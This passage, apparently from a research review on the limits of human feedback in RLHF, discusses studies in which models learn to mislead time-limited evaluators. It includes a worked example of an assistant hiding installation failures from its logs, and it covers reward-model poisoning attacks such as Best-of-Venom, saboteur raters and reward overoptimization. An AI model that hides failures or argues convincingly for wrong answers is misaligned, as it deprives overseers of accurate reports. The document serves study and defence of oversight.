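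The researchers have proposed, but not run, a pilot study that would measure comforting language in three successive versions of one open model. It would use 200 prompts, some about grief or loneliness and others neutral. The pilot would test their measures, but it couldn't show that raters' working conditions caused any difference between versions, because developers may want their models to be warm. The most direct prediction is that a rater's preference for comforting answers grows with exposure to distressing material, and only companies with records of individual raters can check it. A controlled experiment could compare raters' choices under neutral and stressful conditions, but it would need ethical review because it would deliberately distress people.

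## Judgments people cannot make reliably

Raters who are rested, careful and free of shared biases can still choose the wrong answer, because they can't always tell a good answer from one that only looks good. In an early experiment, raters watched two-dimensional video of a simulated robot hand meant to grasp an object. The hand learned to move between the camera and the object, which looked like grasping on the screen.

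Raters may lack time, expertise, or access to what the system did. Someone with three minutes can't read a long contract. Someone who doesn't know the law can read all of it and miss a flaw, and a lawyer with a week can't judge changes to files they haven't been shown. More time helps only with the first problem, an expert helps only with the second, and better records help only with the third. More labels don't help with any of them, because raters with the same limits make the same mistakes, which skew the learned reward as a shared bias does.

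In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) sort problems with human judgment by whether better RLHF could solve them. They consider carelessness, time pressure and missing information tractable. They class two other problems, that people judge difficult tasks badly and that a system can mislead them, as fundamental because a full solution would require a method other than RLHF. In one study they cite, people who had unlimited time to check model-written summaries still missed over half of the critical errors.

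### Raters with three minutes or ten

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether RLHF makes wrong answers harder to catch. They used two tasks with known right answers to compare small language models before and after RLHF.

The question-answering task came from a dataset called QuALITY. The model picked one of two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, from a dataset called APPS, the model wrote a Python program. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct, and they could write and run their own tests. Correct judgments earned higher pay.

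For the questions, the researchers trained against two reward models. One had learned from people's evaluations of similar arguments, and the other from general preferences on Chatbot Arena. The researchers had too few evaluations of programs to fit a reward model. In a pilot study, people usually ran two or three simple tests, so the researchers instead rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests in the dataset.

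| | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in human approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate, before and after | 42.9%, 58.5% | 40.8%, 48.2% | 31.3%, 45.7% |
| Wrong answers accepted, before and after | 41.0%, 65.1% | 46.7%, 70.2% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings, so nearly all the extra approval was undeserved. With the task-specific reward, the evaluators ended up less accurate than chance.

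The evaluators worked at least as hard on the trained models' output, but the wrong answers had become more convincing. Evaluators used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after training, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them. Both versions of the question-answering model invented evidence, but the trained version's inventions were more plausible and its arguments were less often self-contradictory. The trained programming model wrote tangled, hard-to-read code, so evaluators had to rely on their own tests. One of its wrong programs passed all of those tests but only 26.8% of the dataset's tests. The untrained model's wrong program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the dataset's tests, and its error was easy to find.

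When the researchers trained models on true correctness instead, the models' wrong answers misled evaluators far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused the problem.

### A later check of the experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the reward in the original study may have been much more flawed than it would be in practice. They found that the code cut each story to about 480 tokens before the model in training received it. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of the examples then lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward models received none of the story. The model usually couldn't find the right answer and the reward model couldn't recognize it, which left little to learn except how to sound persuasive. When Chandna and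 colleagues reran the original setup, the trained model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time.

They then gave both models the full story, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and made some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original setup it had ended at about 50%. When they shortened the stories again and hid them from the reward model, but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. However, the original pattern of reward rising while accuracy fell did not return, so that result depended on more than the missing text.

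Wen and colleagues replied that the limits were deliberate, because human judges in earlier work had not seen whole stories either. But their own evaluators had the passage, and the published study does not mention that the reward models lacked it.

The check covered only one of the three settings, and Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluations. For programming, they found that the 2024 study's code had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. They did not retrain those models. They also accept that optimizing for human approval creates an incentive to mislead. The 2024 study is still good evidence that people in a hurry accept many well-argued wrong answers, but it now gives only weak support to the claim that ordinary RLHF teaches a model to write them.

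### Looking better than the truth, and paying to impress

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, work out in theory what happens when raters see only part of what a system did. In their model, the rater sees an observation, such as a log, and considers what might have produced it. The rater then judges the system by the average reward over those possibilities, weighted by how likely each one seems. Ordinary RLHF treats these judgments as if the rater had seen everything. With enough data and strong optimization, it therefore picks the policy with the highest apparent reward, where

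apparent reward = true reward + overestimation − underestimation,

each averaged over everything the policy does. Lang and colleagues define two failures by comparing the trained policy with the best possible one:

- Deceptive inflation: raters overestimate the trained policy by more than they would the best one, and it looks better to them.
- Overjustification: raters underestimate the trained policy by less than they would the best one, but its true reward is lower. The policy has given up some real value to make a good impression.

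They compare overjustification to a student spending a whole weekly meeting on last week's work. The adviser is better informed afterward, but no time is left to plan what to do next.

If observations follow predictably from what happened, and training picks a policy that is worse than the best one but looks better, then at least one of two failures must occur: people overestimate the trained policy's reward more than the best policy's, or they underestimate it less. The proof follows from the trained policy having more apparent reward and less true reward than the best one. It doesn't assume any intention to deceive, and it also covers direct preference optimization.

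For an example of deceptive inflation, suppose an assistant has to install a program and the rater sees only the log. (All numbers in this example and the next are invented.) The installation works 60% of the time. Success is worth 10, a failure that appears in the log is worth −5, and not trying is worth 0. A hidden failure is worth −7, because nobody knows to repair it. An assistant that logs its errors averages 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 5 = 4, and one that suppresses them averages 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 7 = 3.2.

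But the log is empty both when the assistant hides a failure and when it doesn't try. If the rater thinks an empty log has a 20% chance of hiding a failure, the rater values it at 0.2 × (−7) = −1.4. Suppressing errors then appears to earn 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 1.4 = 5.44, more than the 4 from honest logging, so training teaches the assistant to hide its failures. Honest logging would look better if the rater put the chance of a hidden failure above 5/7, or about 71%.

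A rater's suspicion can also do harm. Suppose the log records only errors unless the assistant asks for more detail, so a successful installation leaves it empty too. A detailed log would prove that the installation worked, but it wastes the reader's time and lowers the value of success to 8. The table shows how each policy looks to a rater who thinks an empty log has a 20% or a 50% chance of meaning success, and otherwise means the assistant didn't try.

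| What the assistant does | True reward | Apparent reward, 20% trust | Apparent reward, 50% trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installs with the ordinary log | 4 | −0.8 | 1 |
| Installs with the detailed log | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Does not try | 0 | 2 | 5 |

When the rater is distrustful, training favors producing a detailed log, a behavior called overjustification. With a more trusting rater, it favors doing nothing, because the rater will assume the task succeeded. Training never favors attempting the task with an ordinary log, however trusting the rater is, because doing nothing leaves the same empty log as success without risking an error message.

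Lang and colleagues trained simulated policies on two similar installation problems, using an artificial rater. The policies changed their behavior almost exactly where the theory predicted. But these problems are tiny, and real raters don't calculate averages over possible histories.

If raters knew exactly how the policy behaves and reasoned perfectly, their guesses would be right on average, which would close the gap between apparent and true reward. But the policy keeps changing during training, so raters would have to keep updating their knowledge of it.

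### When the true reward can be recovered

A developer who knows what raters believe when they see each log can sometimes work back to the true reward. In the hidden-failure example, labels show that an empty log looks worth −1.4 compared with other outcomes. The developer knows that this is an average:

0.8 × (value of not trying) + 0.2 × (value of a hidden failure) = −1.4.

The equation holds if not trying is worth 0 and a hidden failure is worth −7, but it also holds if they are worth −2 and 1, which would teach the assistant that hiding a failure is better than not trying. More labels on empty logs can't settle which pair is right. If people also label a log that reads "installation not attempted", those labels fix the value of not trying at 0, so the value of a hidden failure must be −7.

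Lang and colleagues prove in general that, even with unlimited labels and perfect knowledge of raters' beliefs, the true reward can be recovered only if no other reward function would give the same averages for every observation. Reward functions that differ only by a constant added to everything count as the same, because the constant never matters. They call whatever remains undetermined the ambiguity. Some ambiguity remains in their version of the hidden-failure problem, because a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant was suppressing errors. There is none in their version of the detailed-log problem.

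In four simulated cases where ordinary RLHF had missed the best policy, the correction found it in three. The paper attributes one of those successes to luck, since the theory predicted some ambiguity there. Small mistakes about what raters believe cause only small mistakes in the recovered reward when there is no ambiguity, but when there is some, the corrected reward may be even worse than the uncorrected one.

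Nobody can write down a person's beliefs about every possible history of a computer system. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, suggest modeling beliefs about a smaller number of features, such as whether a robot hand grasped a ball. The rater's judgment is then the sum of each feature's value multiplied by how strongly the rater believes the feature is present. If the hand only hovered in front of the ball, but a rater believed it held the ball and praised it, the developer can credit the praise to grasping rather than hovering.

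Modeling raters' beliefs applies when raters lack expertise as well as when they lack access to information, since a rater can read every line of a proof and still misjudge whether it is correct. Researchers can recover the true reward if raters' beliefs vary enough, across everything they see, to separate the values of all the features that can occur. Lang and Forré propose using large pretrained models to estimate these beliefs, but they have not yet tested the idea in experiments.

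### More time, more expertise and AI critics

The simplest remedies are to give raters more time and to hire better ones. Time clearly matters in the QuALITY task, because the dataset's right answers came from people who had no time limit. But OpenAI's work with code reviewers suggests that time and experience have limits. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes contractors with a median of five years' experience in Python who spent about fifty minutes on each review but still caught far fewer planted bugs than language models did. Some of them didn't know the software library that a program used, and more time would not have helped much with that.

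Time for research can also make people more confident without making them right. For *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) recruited 106 freelancers to judge GPT-4's answers to questions about law, surgery and translation from the constructed language Lojban. After researching the questions online, participants were more confident in the model's answers, even the wrong ones. Half of them also got a list of questions to investigate, written by GPT-4, but the list gave them no overall advantage.

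Another approach is to have an AI critic point out possible faults to the rater. To train one, called CriticGPT, McAleese and colleagues paid contractors to hide subtle bugs in programs and describe them. The contractors then ranked critiques of those programs, knowing which bugs a good critique should catch, and the researchers used these rankings for RLHF. On naturally occurring mistakes, contractors preferred the models' critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

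The researchers also ran the critic on answers from ChatGPT's training data that a first rater had called flawless. When the critic reported a problem, a second person agreed 24% of the time that it was serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Without critiques, a second rater gave a similarly poor rating only 6% of the time. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because the 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged, which were probably worse to begin with.

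The critic also reported bugs that did not exist, much more often than people did. Contractors who worked with it were about as thorough as the critic alone and invented fewer bugs. McAleese and colleagues did not test whether a policy trained on the improved labels would be better, and they warn that critics could give all raters the same new bias.

### Whether assisted raters do better

People helped by an AI should at least do better than someone who simply believes it. In an earlier experiment by Recchia and colleagues, people who could chat with GPT-3.5 answered 69% of difficult questions correctly, while the model alone answered 75% correctly. Participants who also saw the model's arguments for both answers reached 73%, not significantly different from the model alone.

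The same researchers reanalyzed a 2022 study in which people working with a model had outscored both the model alone and people alone. On factual questions, participants did best when they didn't talk to the model, and worse the longer they talked. They may have answered on their own when they knew the answer and trusted the model when they didn't. That strategy raises scores, but people who use it can't catch the model's mistakes on questions they know nothing about.

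The strongest positive result comes from Google DeepMind's *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), in which people checked 1,918 sentences from the Gemini chatbot's answers for factual accuracy. Single raters were right 75.1% of the time and a majority vote 80.6%, while an AI fact-checker with a search engine was right 87.7% of the time. However, on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the majority vote. Giving people those sentences and leaving the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

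The researchers then tried different kinds of help on the difficult sentences. When raters saw only the AI's search results and quotations from its sources, their accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% where the AI's own verdict was right, and did not fall where it was wrong. When they also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, their accuracy rose to 86% where the AI was right, but was significantly worse than that of unassisted raters where the AI was wrong. Showing the evidence without the verdict worked best, and with this help the combined accuracy of people and AI reached 91.3%.

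Practice may explain part of that last gain, because the assisted raters worked later than the unassisted ones and many could have done the task before. In a further round, unassisted raters improved from 75.1% to 82.7%, and the combined accuracy without assistance was 90.3%. The search results and quotations no longer helped, and showing the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made raters worse. The reference answers came from skilled people, so the experiment can't show how assisted raters would do on facts that nobody can check.

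In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments on little-known scientific and technical topics, with 507 participants in total. About half began with a false belief about the topic. After reading a three-round debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, participants chose the true statement 57.6% of the time, up from 41.3%. A single AI adviser, which argued for the true statement in some sessions and the false one in others, did not improve accuracy, which went from 51.3% to 48.8%. Groups whose members' votes carried different weights did best, improving from 45.8% to 65.3%.

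This is a real gain, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing between two statements. Jain and colleagues found no benefit from one round of debate. Debate may need several rounds to work, or it may help mainly when people start out misinformed.

Even experts who notice an AI's mistake may not act on it. *EduPanel* (2026) reports a test in which experts reviewed an AI judge's ratings of teaching videos, after errors had been planted in some of the ratings. The experts caught 44% of the errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct outputs. But they revised only 21% of their own ratings where the AI was wrong, hardly more than the 17% where it was right. If the ratings are used for training, an error that an expert notices but doesn't correct does as much damage as one nobody noticed.

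People may find it easier to judge a criticism than the original answer. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025), a small model correctly answered 46.1% of a set of Chinese mathematics exam questions. People were right 53.1% of the time when they critiqued its answers, and 56.3% when they assessed critiques of those answers. These results are encouraging, but the model was weak. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), earlier research on four oversight games, including debate, found that overseers succeeded less often in every game as the system they oversaw grew stronger.

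## AI-written, careless and hostile feedback

The raters described so far gave their sincere opinions, even when they were mistaken, biased or unqualified to judge. Other raters may submit a chatbot's choice as their own, click without reading, or pick the worse answer on purpose. These labels look the same in the dataset but affect the reward differently. A chatbot's labels pass on its preferences, random clicks weaken the reward, and hostile labels push it in the wrong direction.

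### The contractors who rate ChatGPT

In September 2026 the news site 404 Media published two reports on people who do this work for OpenAI. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) describes a project in which hundreds of contractors read real conversations with ChatGPT. They read the user's prompt, summarize what the user seems to want, and then rate and critique several replies. Internal documents show that the contractors are supposed to make ChatGPT less sycophantic and less inclined to present itself as a person, so OpenAI is relying on them to correct a bias that earlier feedback helped create. According to *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic also uses human reviewers for users who have turned on the setting that allows this.

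The second report, *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), drew on other internal documents and on interviews with three contractors who worked on various OpenAI projects. According to one document, a project can include more than ten thousand contractors. Contractors may not use AI for their work, and other contractors review what they submit. The reviewers may not use AI either, not even Grammarly or machine translation, and they may not use AI detectors, which their instructions describe as unreliable. Instead, they look for repetitive words, heavy use of dashes, and work finished very quickly. They must judge the overall pattern and never explain their suspicions to the contractor, who could then hide the signs.

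Two of the three contractors said people had lost their jobs for using AI, and one said it happened "all the time". One contractor admitted using AI and showed Cox what appeared to be a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of the work. Two of the contractors had worked for Mercor, a company that supplies experts to AI developers. Mercor replied that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects, and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so. OpenAI declined to comment on the dismissals, according to the passage quoted in Slashdot's *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired For Using AI To Train the AI* (2026).

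The contractors all spoke anonymously, and nobody has published a count of the dismissals or the labels involved. "All the time" is one person's impression. But according to Futurism, a Mercor spokeswoman confirmed to the *Wall Street Journal* that the company had caught some contractors using AI to rate AI outputs, and said that contractors have to install time-tracking software.

The reviewers' methods work better on written critiques than on the ratings that accompany them. A contractor who asks a chatbot which reply is better and then selects that reply leaves no repetitive words or dashes to detect, and can wait a few minutes before clicking so that the response time looks normal.

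### What a chatbot's labels pass on

The best-known estimate of how often crowd workers use AI comes from *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023). Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk summarized research abstracts, and the researchers estimated from their keystrokes and writing style that 33% to 46% of them had used a language model. This estimate can't be carried over to preference labels, because a chatbot saves much more effort on writing a summary than on choosing between two answers. Chatbots have also become far better and more popular since 2023. There seems to be no comparable public estimate for preference labels.

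AI-written labels may be more accurate than the ones they replace. In the Google DeepMind experiment, the AI checked facts more accurately than single raters did. But raters who consult the same chatbot share its errors. As an invented example, suppose two answers are equally good and 20% of raters use a chatbot that always picks the more confident one, while the other raters are honest and split evenly. The more confident answer gets 60% of the labels, and the reward model learns a gap of log(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.41 in its favor. At an optimization pressure β of 10, its odds rise by a factor of 58. As with other shared biases, adding raters or checking their agreement doesn't help.

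AI judges have many biases to pass on. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz et al., 2026) lists earlier findings that they favor long answers, answers in a particular position, and text that resembles their own. They also give in easily to pushback. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), an experimenter challenged the choices of thirteen models, and the median model abandoned its choice about 91% of the time. A chatbot will therefore often agree with a rater who asks it to confirm a choice they already lean toward.

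A developer who openly uses an AI judge knows which labels it produced and can test it for these biases. If annotators secretly use AI, the developer mistakes its labels for human ones and may even use them as the standard for testing AI judges.

Labels can also carry preferences that have nothing to do with the answers. Magistrali and colleagues had a small language model continue lists of numbers. The judge was a second copy of the model, with an instruction saying that it loved a certain animal. For each prompt, the researchers compared five continuations. They labeled the one whose probability the instruction raised most as preferred and the one whose probability it raised least as rejected. Training on these labels made the first model more likely to name that animal as its favorite, although the labeled continuations contained only numbers. Training on the reversed labels made it less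 likely to do so. The effect was weak for one of the three animals.

*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) found the same kind of transfer in reinforcement learning, where a judge that preferred a particular animal scored lists of numbers or invented words. The study compared training runs whose judges preferred different animals. Of 46 combinations of model, judge, type of list and pair of animals, 17 showed a statistically reliable shift toward the judge's animal. The shifts were small, and in several cases the answers the model gave did not change. But judges that preferred rude, harsh or persuasive answers did affect the trained models' answers in some settings.

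Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the judge came from a different model family, so a contractor who uses ChatGPT to rate ChatGPT is closer to the risky case than one who uses a competitor's chatbot. But both experiments used feedback computed from the judge's internal probabilities, while a contractor gets only the chatbot's stated choice, which contains much less information about hidden traits. The ordinary biases toward length and style are a more serious concern because they don't depend on the two models being related.

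### Whether one saboteur matters

A fourth contractor, who had trained models for various AI companies, told Cox that they either chose outputs at random or deliberately picked the worst one. The contractor doubted that this made much difference, since hundreds of other people were rating too. This account is also anonymous, and it doesn't show that any OpenAI model was affected.

The Bradley-Terry model gives an answer. At a true reward gap of 2, careful raters choose the better answer 88.1% of the time. If 5% of raters choose at random, the share of labels for the better answer is

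0.95 × 88.1% + 0.05 × 50% = 86.2%,

and the reward model learns a gap of 1.83. If those 5% always choose the worse answer instead, the share is 0.95 × 88.1% = 83.7% and the learned gap is 1.63. A single saboteur among 300 raters would lower the gap only to 1.97. If the sabotage is spread evenly over the data, the contractor is right that it hardly matters.

Now suppose that the hostile 5% of labels all fall on one topic, which makes up 10% of the comparisons. Half of the labels on that topic are then hostile, and the better answer gets only 0.5 × 88.1% = 44.0% of them all. The learned gap is −0.24, so the reward model scores the worse answer higher. The table shows how this affects a policy that gives the better answer 10% of the time before training. All the numbers are invented.

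| Raters | Learned gap | Chance of the better answer, β = 1 | Chance of the better answer, β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All careful | 2 | 45.1% | 97.8% |
| 5% choose at random | 1.83 | 40.9% | 96.4% |
| 5% always choose the worse answer | 1.63 | 36.3% | 93.7% |
| Half of those on one topic always choose the worse answer | −0.24 | 8.0% | 5.1% |

In the first three rows, harder training makes up for most of the damage. In the last row it makes things worse.

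Raters who choose at random can't reverse the reward, however many there are. If they produced half of the labels on a topic, the learned gap would still be 0.80 in the right direction. Hostile raters reverse the reward once they supply more than about 43% of the labels on a topic. Only colleagues who rate the same kind of question can therefore offset a hostile rater. There may be two or three of them for a medical specialty or a less common language, and most comparisons in a dataset like InstructGPT's had only one rater. Contractors on Project Lily also choose their own tasks from a dashboard, which might let a saboteur concentrate on one subject.

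Developers can catch the crudest sabotage by giving some comparisons to several people. At a gap of 2, two careful raters agree with each other 79% of the time. Someone who clicks at random agrees with a careful rater 50% of the time, and someone who always picks the worse answer agrees 12% of the time, so a hundred shared comparisons would expose both. The developer could then flip the second person's labels and use them. Real comparisons are often closer than this, which makes the differences smaller. A saboteur who is honest except on one topic is harder to catch. If that topic makes up 2% of the work, the saboteur agrees with careful raters 77.7% of the time, almost as often as they agree with each other. To find that person, a developer would have to compare agreement topic by topic, with enough shared comparisons on each.

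### Careless labels in practice

The arithmetic assumes that raters who don't read choose at random, but people in a hurry may share a habit, such as picking the longer answer, which would bias the reward model. If 5% of raters always do this and the rest split evenly between two equally good answers, the reward model learns a gap of 0.10 in favor of the longer one. That gap is small, but at a β of 30 it multiplies the odds of the longer answer by 20.

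Some evidence suggests that inconsistent raters lean in a particular direction. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out that people often answer survey questions on which they have no opinion, and argue that raters do too, especially on questions of values. When they removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. If those raters had clicked at random, removing them should have changed close verdicts but would not usually have moved all the ratings the same way. Inconsistent raters aren't necessarily careless, though. Some may have found the questions difficult, and removing them could also remove a point of view.

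Asking raters to explain their choices is a weaker safeguard than it seems. Wu had 50 people compare chatbot answers and justify their choices, but sometimes presented the rejected answer as the one they had chosen. Participants missed the swap in 91% of 200 such trials. One participant picked an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, but was then shown the other answer, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, and praised it as specific and accurate. Justifications for choices that participants hadn't made were as long as their genuine ones and took as long to write. A developer therefore can't conclude from a sensible justification that the rater considered the choice carefully. The participants weren't necessarily careless, since they may have trusted the page and forgotten details of unfamiliar texts.

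Wu also measured how wrong labels affect reward models by swapping the preferred and rejected answers in some of Anthropic's comparisons. Swapping 10% of labels at random lowered accuracy on pairs by only 0.9 percentage points, which few developers would notice. The average gap between the two answers' scores shrank faster. For a model with 86 million parameters, swapping 16% of labels halved the gap, while for one with 2 billion it took 33%. At 50%, where the labels contain no information, the answer the reward model scored highest out of 64 was no better than one picked at random, yet the top score kept rising as the number of candidates grew. This model's scores also correlated more closely with answer length than those of a model trained on the original labels.

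In one study, swapping labels on the closest 30% of pairs nearly destroyed the reward signal, while swapping them on the clearest 30% left it largely intact. Bukharin and colleagues, however, severely damaged a simulated robot's training by flipping the clearest comparisons. The two studies used very different tasks, and the first measured the gap between scores while the second measured the robot's true reward. It is not clear which result would hold for a large chatbot. Careless raters are most likely to make mistakes on close calls, whereas a saboteur might prefer clear cases, where it is easy to tell which answer is worse.

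### An adversary who controls a fixed share of the data

A real attacker may not behave like the raters in these examples, so theorists use a contamination model to cover every possible attack. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2024) uses a version in which an attacker inspects a dataset of N comparisons and then changes up to ε × N of them in any way, whether in the labels, the answers, or both. The developer knows ε, or at least an upper limit on it, but not which comparisons the attacker changed.

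An attacker who sees the labels before changing any is stronger than a group of hostile raters, who can't see the other labels. At a gap of 2, hostile raters must supply 43% of a topic's labels to reverse the reward. The attacker needs to change only 38%, because they can skip labels that already favor the worse answer.

Mandal and colleagues defend against this with trimming. Their method alternates between two steps:

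1. Find the share ε of comparisons that fit the current rewards worst, and set them aside.
2. Fit the rewards again to the remaining comparisons.

The method stops when the fit hardly improves. If the attacker may also have changed the answers, the method first removes answers with unusual features. When the data don't cover every kind of answer well, it keeps a set of rewards consistent with the comparisons and plans for the least favorable one, so the policy doesn't rely on a high score that few labels support.

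The guarantee limits how far the resulting policy's true reward can fall below the best policy's. If the comparisons cover all features well, the limit is almost proportional to ε, the attacker's share. Under two weaker conditions on coverage, it is proportional to the square root or the fourth root of ε. Reducing ε from 4% to 1% cuts the limit by a factor of about 4, 2 or 1.4, respectively.

These results show how the damage grows, but they are little help in estimating its actual size in a chatbot. The proofs assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, and the limits also grow with the number of features. The square-root limit includes a factor of that number to the power of 1.5. With 4,000 features, a plausible number for a language model's internal representation, this factor is about 250,000, so the limit is far above any loss that could occur. Mandal and colleagues leave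 more general reward models to future work.

More data doesn't solve the problem, because the attacker's share stays the same. For the same reason, the guarantee for R3M doesn't apply here. In related problems, even the best possible guarantee worsens in proportion to ε, according to *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026).

Some damage is unavoidable. If the better answer on a topic gets 88.1% of the honest labels and an attacker changes 76.2% of all the labels on that topic, the better answer is left with 11.9%, the same share it would get from honest raters with the opposite preference. The labels look the same in both cases, so no method of trimming or correction can help. An attacker with 1% of the whole dataset can do this to any topic that makes up no more than about 1.3% of it. To tell the two cases apart, the developer needs information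 from outside the dataset, such as labels from people it has reason to trust.

### Best-of-Venom

Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-Venom*, measured how a small share of hostile data affects reward models and policies. They added comparisons to two public datasets to make a language model mention a particular company or group favorably or unfavorably. The additions amounted to 1% of the larger dataset and just under 5% of the smaller one.

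| | 1% added | 4.6% added |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model prefers the attacker's kind of answer to the one people chose, before | 65% | 22% |
| The same, after | 90% | 88% |
| Accuracy on ordinary comparisons, before and after | 72.6%, 72.7% | 71.8%, 71.8% |

The last row is the most worrying for a developer, because the usual test of a reward model would have shown nothing wrong.

The researchers then trained an 11-billion-parameter model in three rounds on the answers that the reward model ranked highest. They counted an attack as successful if the intended mentions kept increasing and ended up in at least 10% of answers, and 18 of 24 attacks succeeded. In ten of the twelve attempts at favorable mentions, at least 95% of the final answers contained one, often where it was irrelevant. Unfavorable mentions were harder to produce, and in five cases they stayed at or below 3%. Attacks this blatant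 would be easy to notice in the finished model. The researchers did not test attacks that affected only a few kinds of prompt, which would be harder to notice.

The hostile data had entered both the initial fine-tuning and the reward model. To test a defense, the researchers had a reward model trained only on clean data choose among the compromised model's answers. After the fine-tuning and after the first round, it picked few answers containing the mention the attacker wanted, even though they were available. Once most of the candidates contained the mention, it picked them too. Baumgärtner and colleagues therefore recommend getting the reward model's data from a trusted source, or at least from a different source than the fine-tuning data. They did not retrain a model on the clean reward model's choices, so their test doesn't show whether the mentions would disappear if the clean reward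 model were used from the start. The defense also protects only developers who use a separate reward model, which direct preference optimization does not have.

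## What happens when an imperfect reward is optimized

A developer who removed every hostile, careless and biased label could still end up with a bad policy, because the reward model learns from answers that raters compared, and training then moves the policy toward answers unlike any of them. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes a GPT model whose reward model scored the sentiment of its text. Descriptions of wedding parties scored very highly, so the GPT model learned to steer its text toward a wedding party whatever the prompt. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) reports that a reward model had learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies.

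Both failures can happen even when every label is correct. Raters can reasonably prefer a cheerful text to a gloomy one without wanting every text to include a wedding.

### Accurate labels, wrong reward

In this invented example, the starting policy gives a plain answer 90% of the time, with a true reward of 0, and a good answer 10% of the time, with a true reward of 2. About once in 100,000 attempts it gives a strange answer, such as a page of soothing phrases, with a true reward of −3. Raters who make 10,000 comparisons will probably never see one. The reward model scores plain and good answers correctly, but with no comparisons to learn from, it gives the strange answer a 4. The table shows the ideal solution for these scores.

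| Optimization pressure β | Strange answers | Average score | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.03% | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.5% | 1.73 | 1.69 |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.03 | 1.77 |
| 4 | 22.9% | 2.45 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 68.8% | 3.38 | −1.44 |

Training against this reward model helps up to a β of 3. By a β of 5, it has ruined the policy, even though the reward model's score has kept rising. This is overoptimization, and it occurred even though all the labels were correct.

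The error in a score has two parts:

score − considered judgment = (score − raters' verdict) + (raters' verdict − considered judgment).

A reward model can score an answer too highly because the model itself is wrong or because the labels it learned from are corrupted. These problems need different remedies. If the model favors a strange answer that raters would reject, the developer can show them that answer, and a few such labels would correct the score. But if the raters themselves like soothing phrases too much, collecting more of their labels would only reinforce the mistake.

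The two errors can also multiply each other. In an earlier example, raters' slight preference for longer answers produced a reward gap of 0.20. Suppose 100 extra words produce that gap, and the raters only compared answers of 100 to 300 words (these figures are also invented). A reward model that extends the trend in a straight line will score a 2,000-word answer 3.8 points above a 100-word one. The raters would never have endorsed that gap, which comes from extending their small bias far beyond the lengths they compared.

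### The measurements of 2022

Stiennon and colleagues had already seen summaries get worse under strong optimization. Collecting enough human labels to measure this effect properly is too expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of humans. They treated its scores as the true reward, which they called the gold reward. The model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, always choosing the one it scored higher, and the researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those labels. They then optimized policies against the smaller models and tracked the gold reward.

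The labels contained no errors, since the gold reward was the truth by definition. The gold reward still rose and then fell. Two formulas fitted the curves well:

best-of-N selection: R(d) = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d × (a − b × log d).

R(d) is the gain in gold reward over the starting policy, and d is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the starting one. The constants a and b come from fitting the curve and differ between the two methods and from one reward model to another. Roughly, a describes how fast real quality improves at first, and b how fast the improvement diminishes. (Gao and colleagues write α and β, but β already stands for optimization pressure here.) Gao and colleagues note that the second formula probably fails very close to the starting policy, where its slope is infinite.

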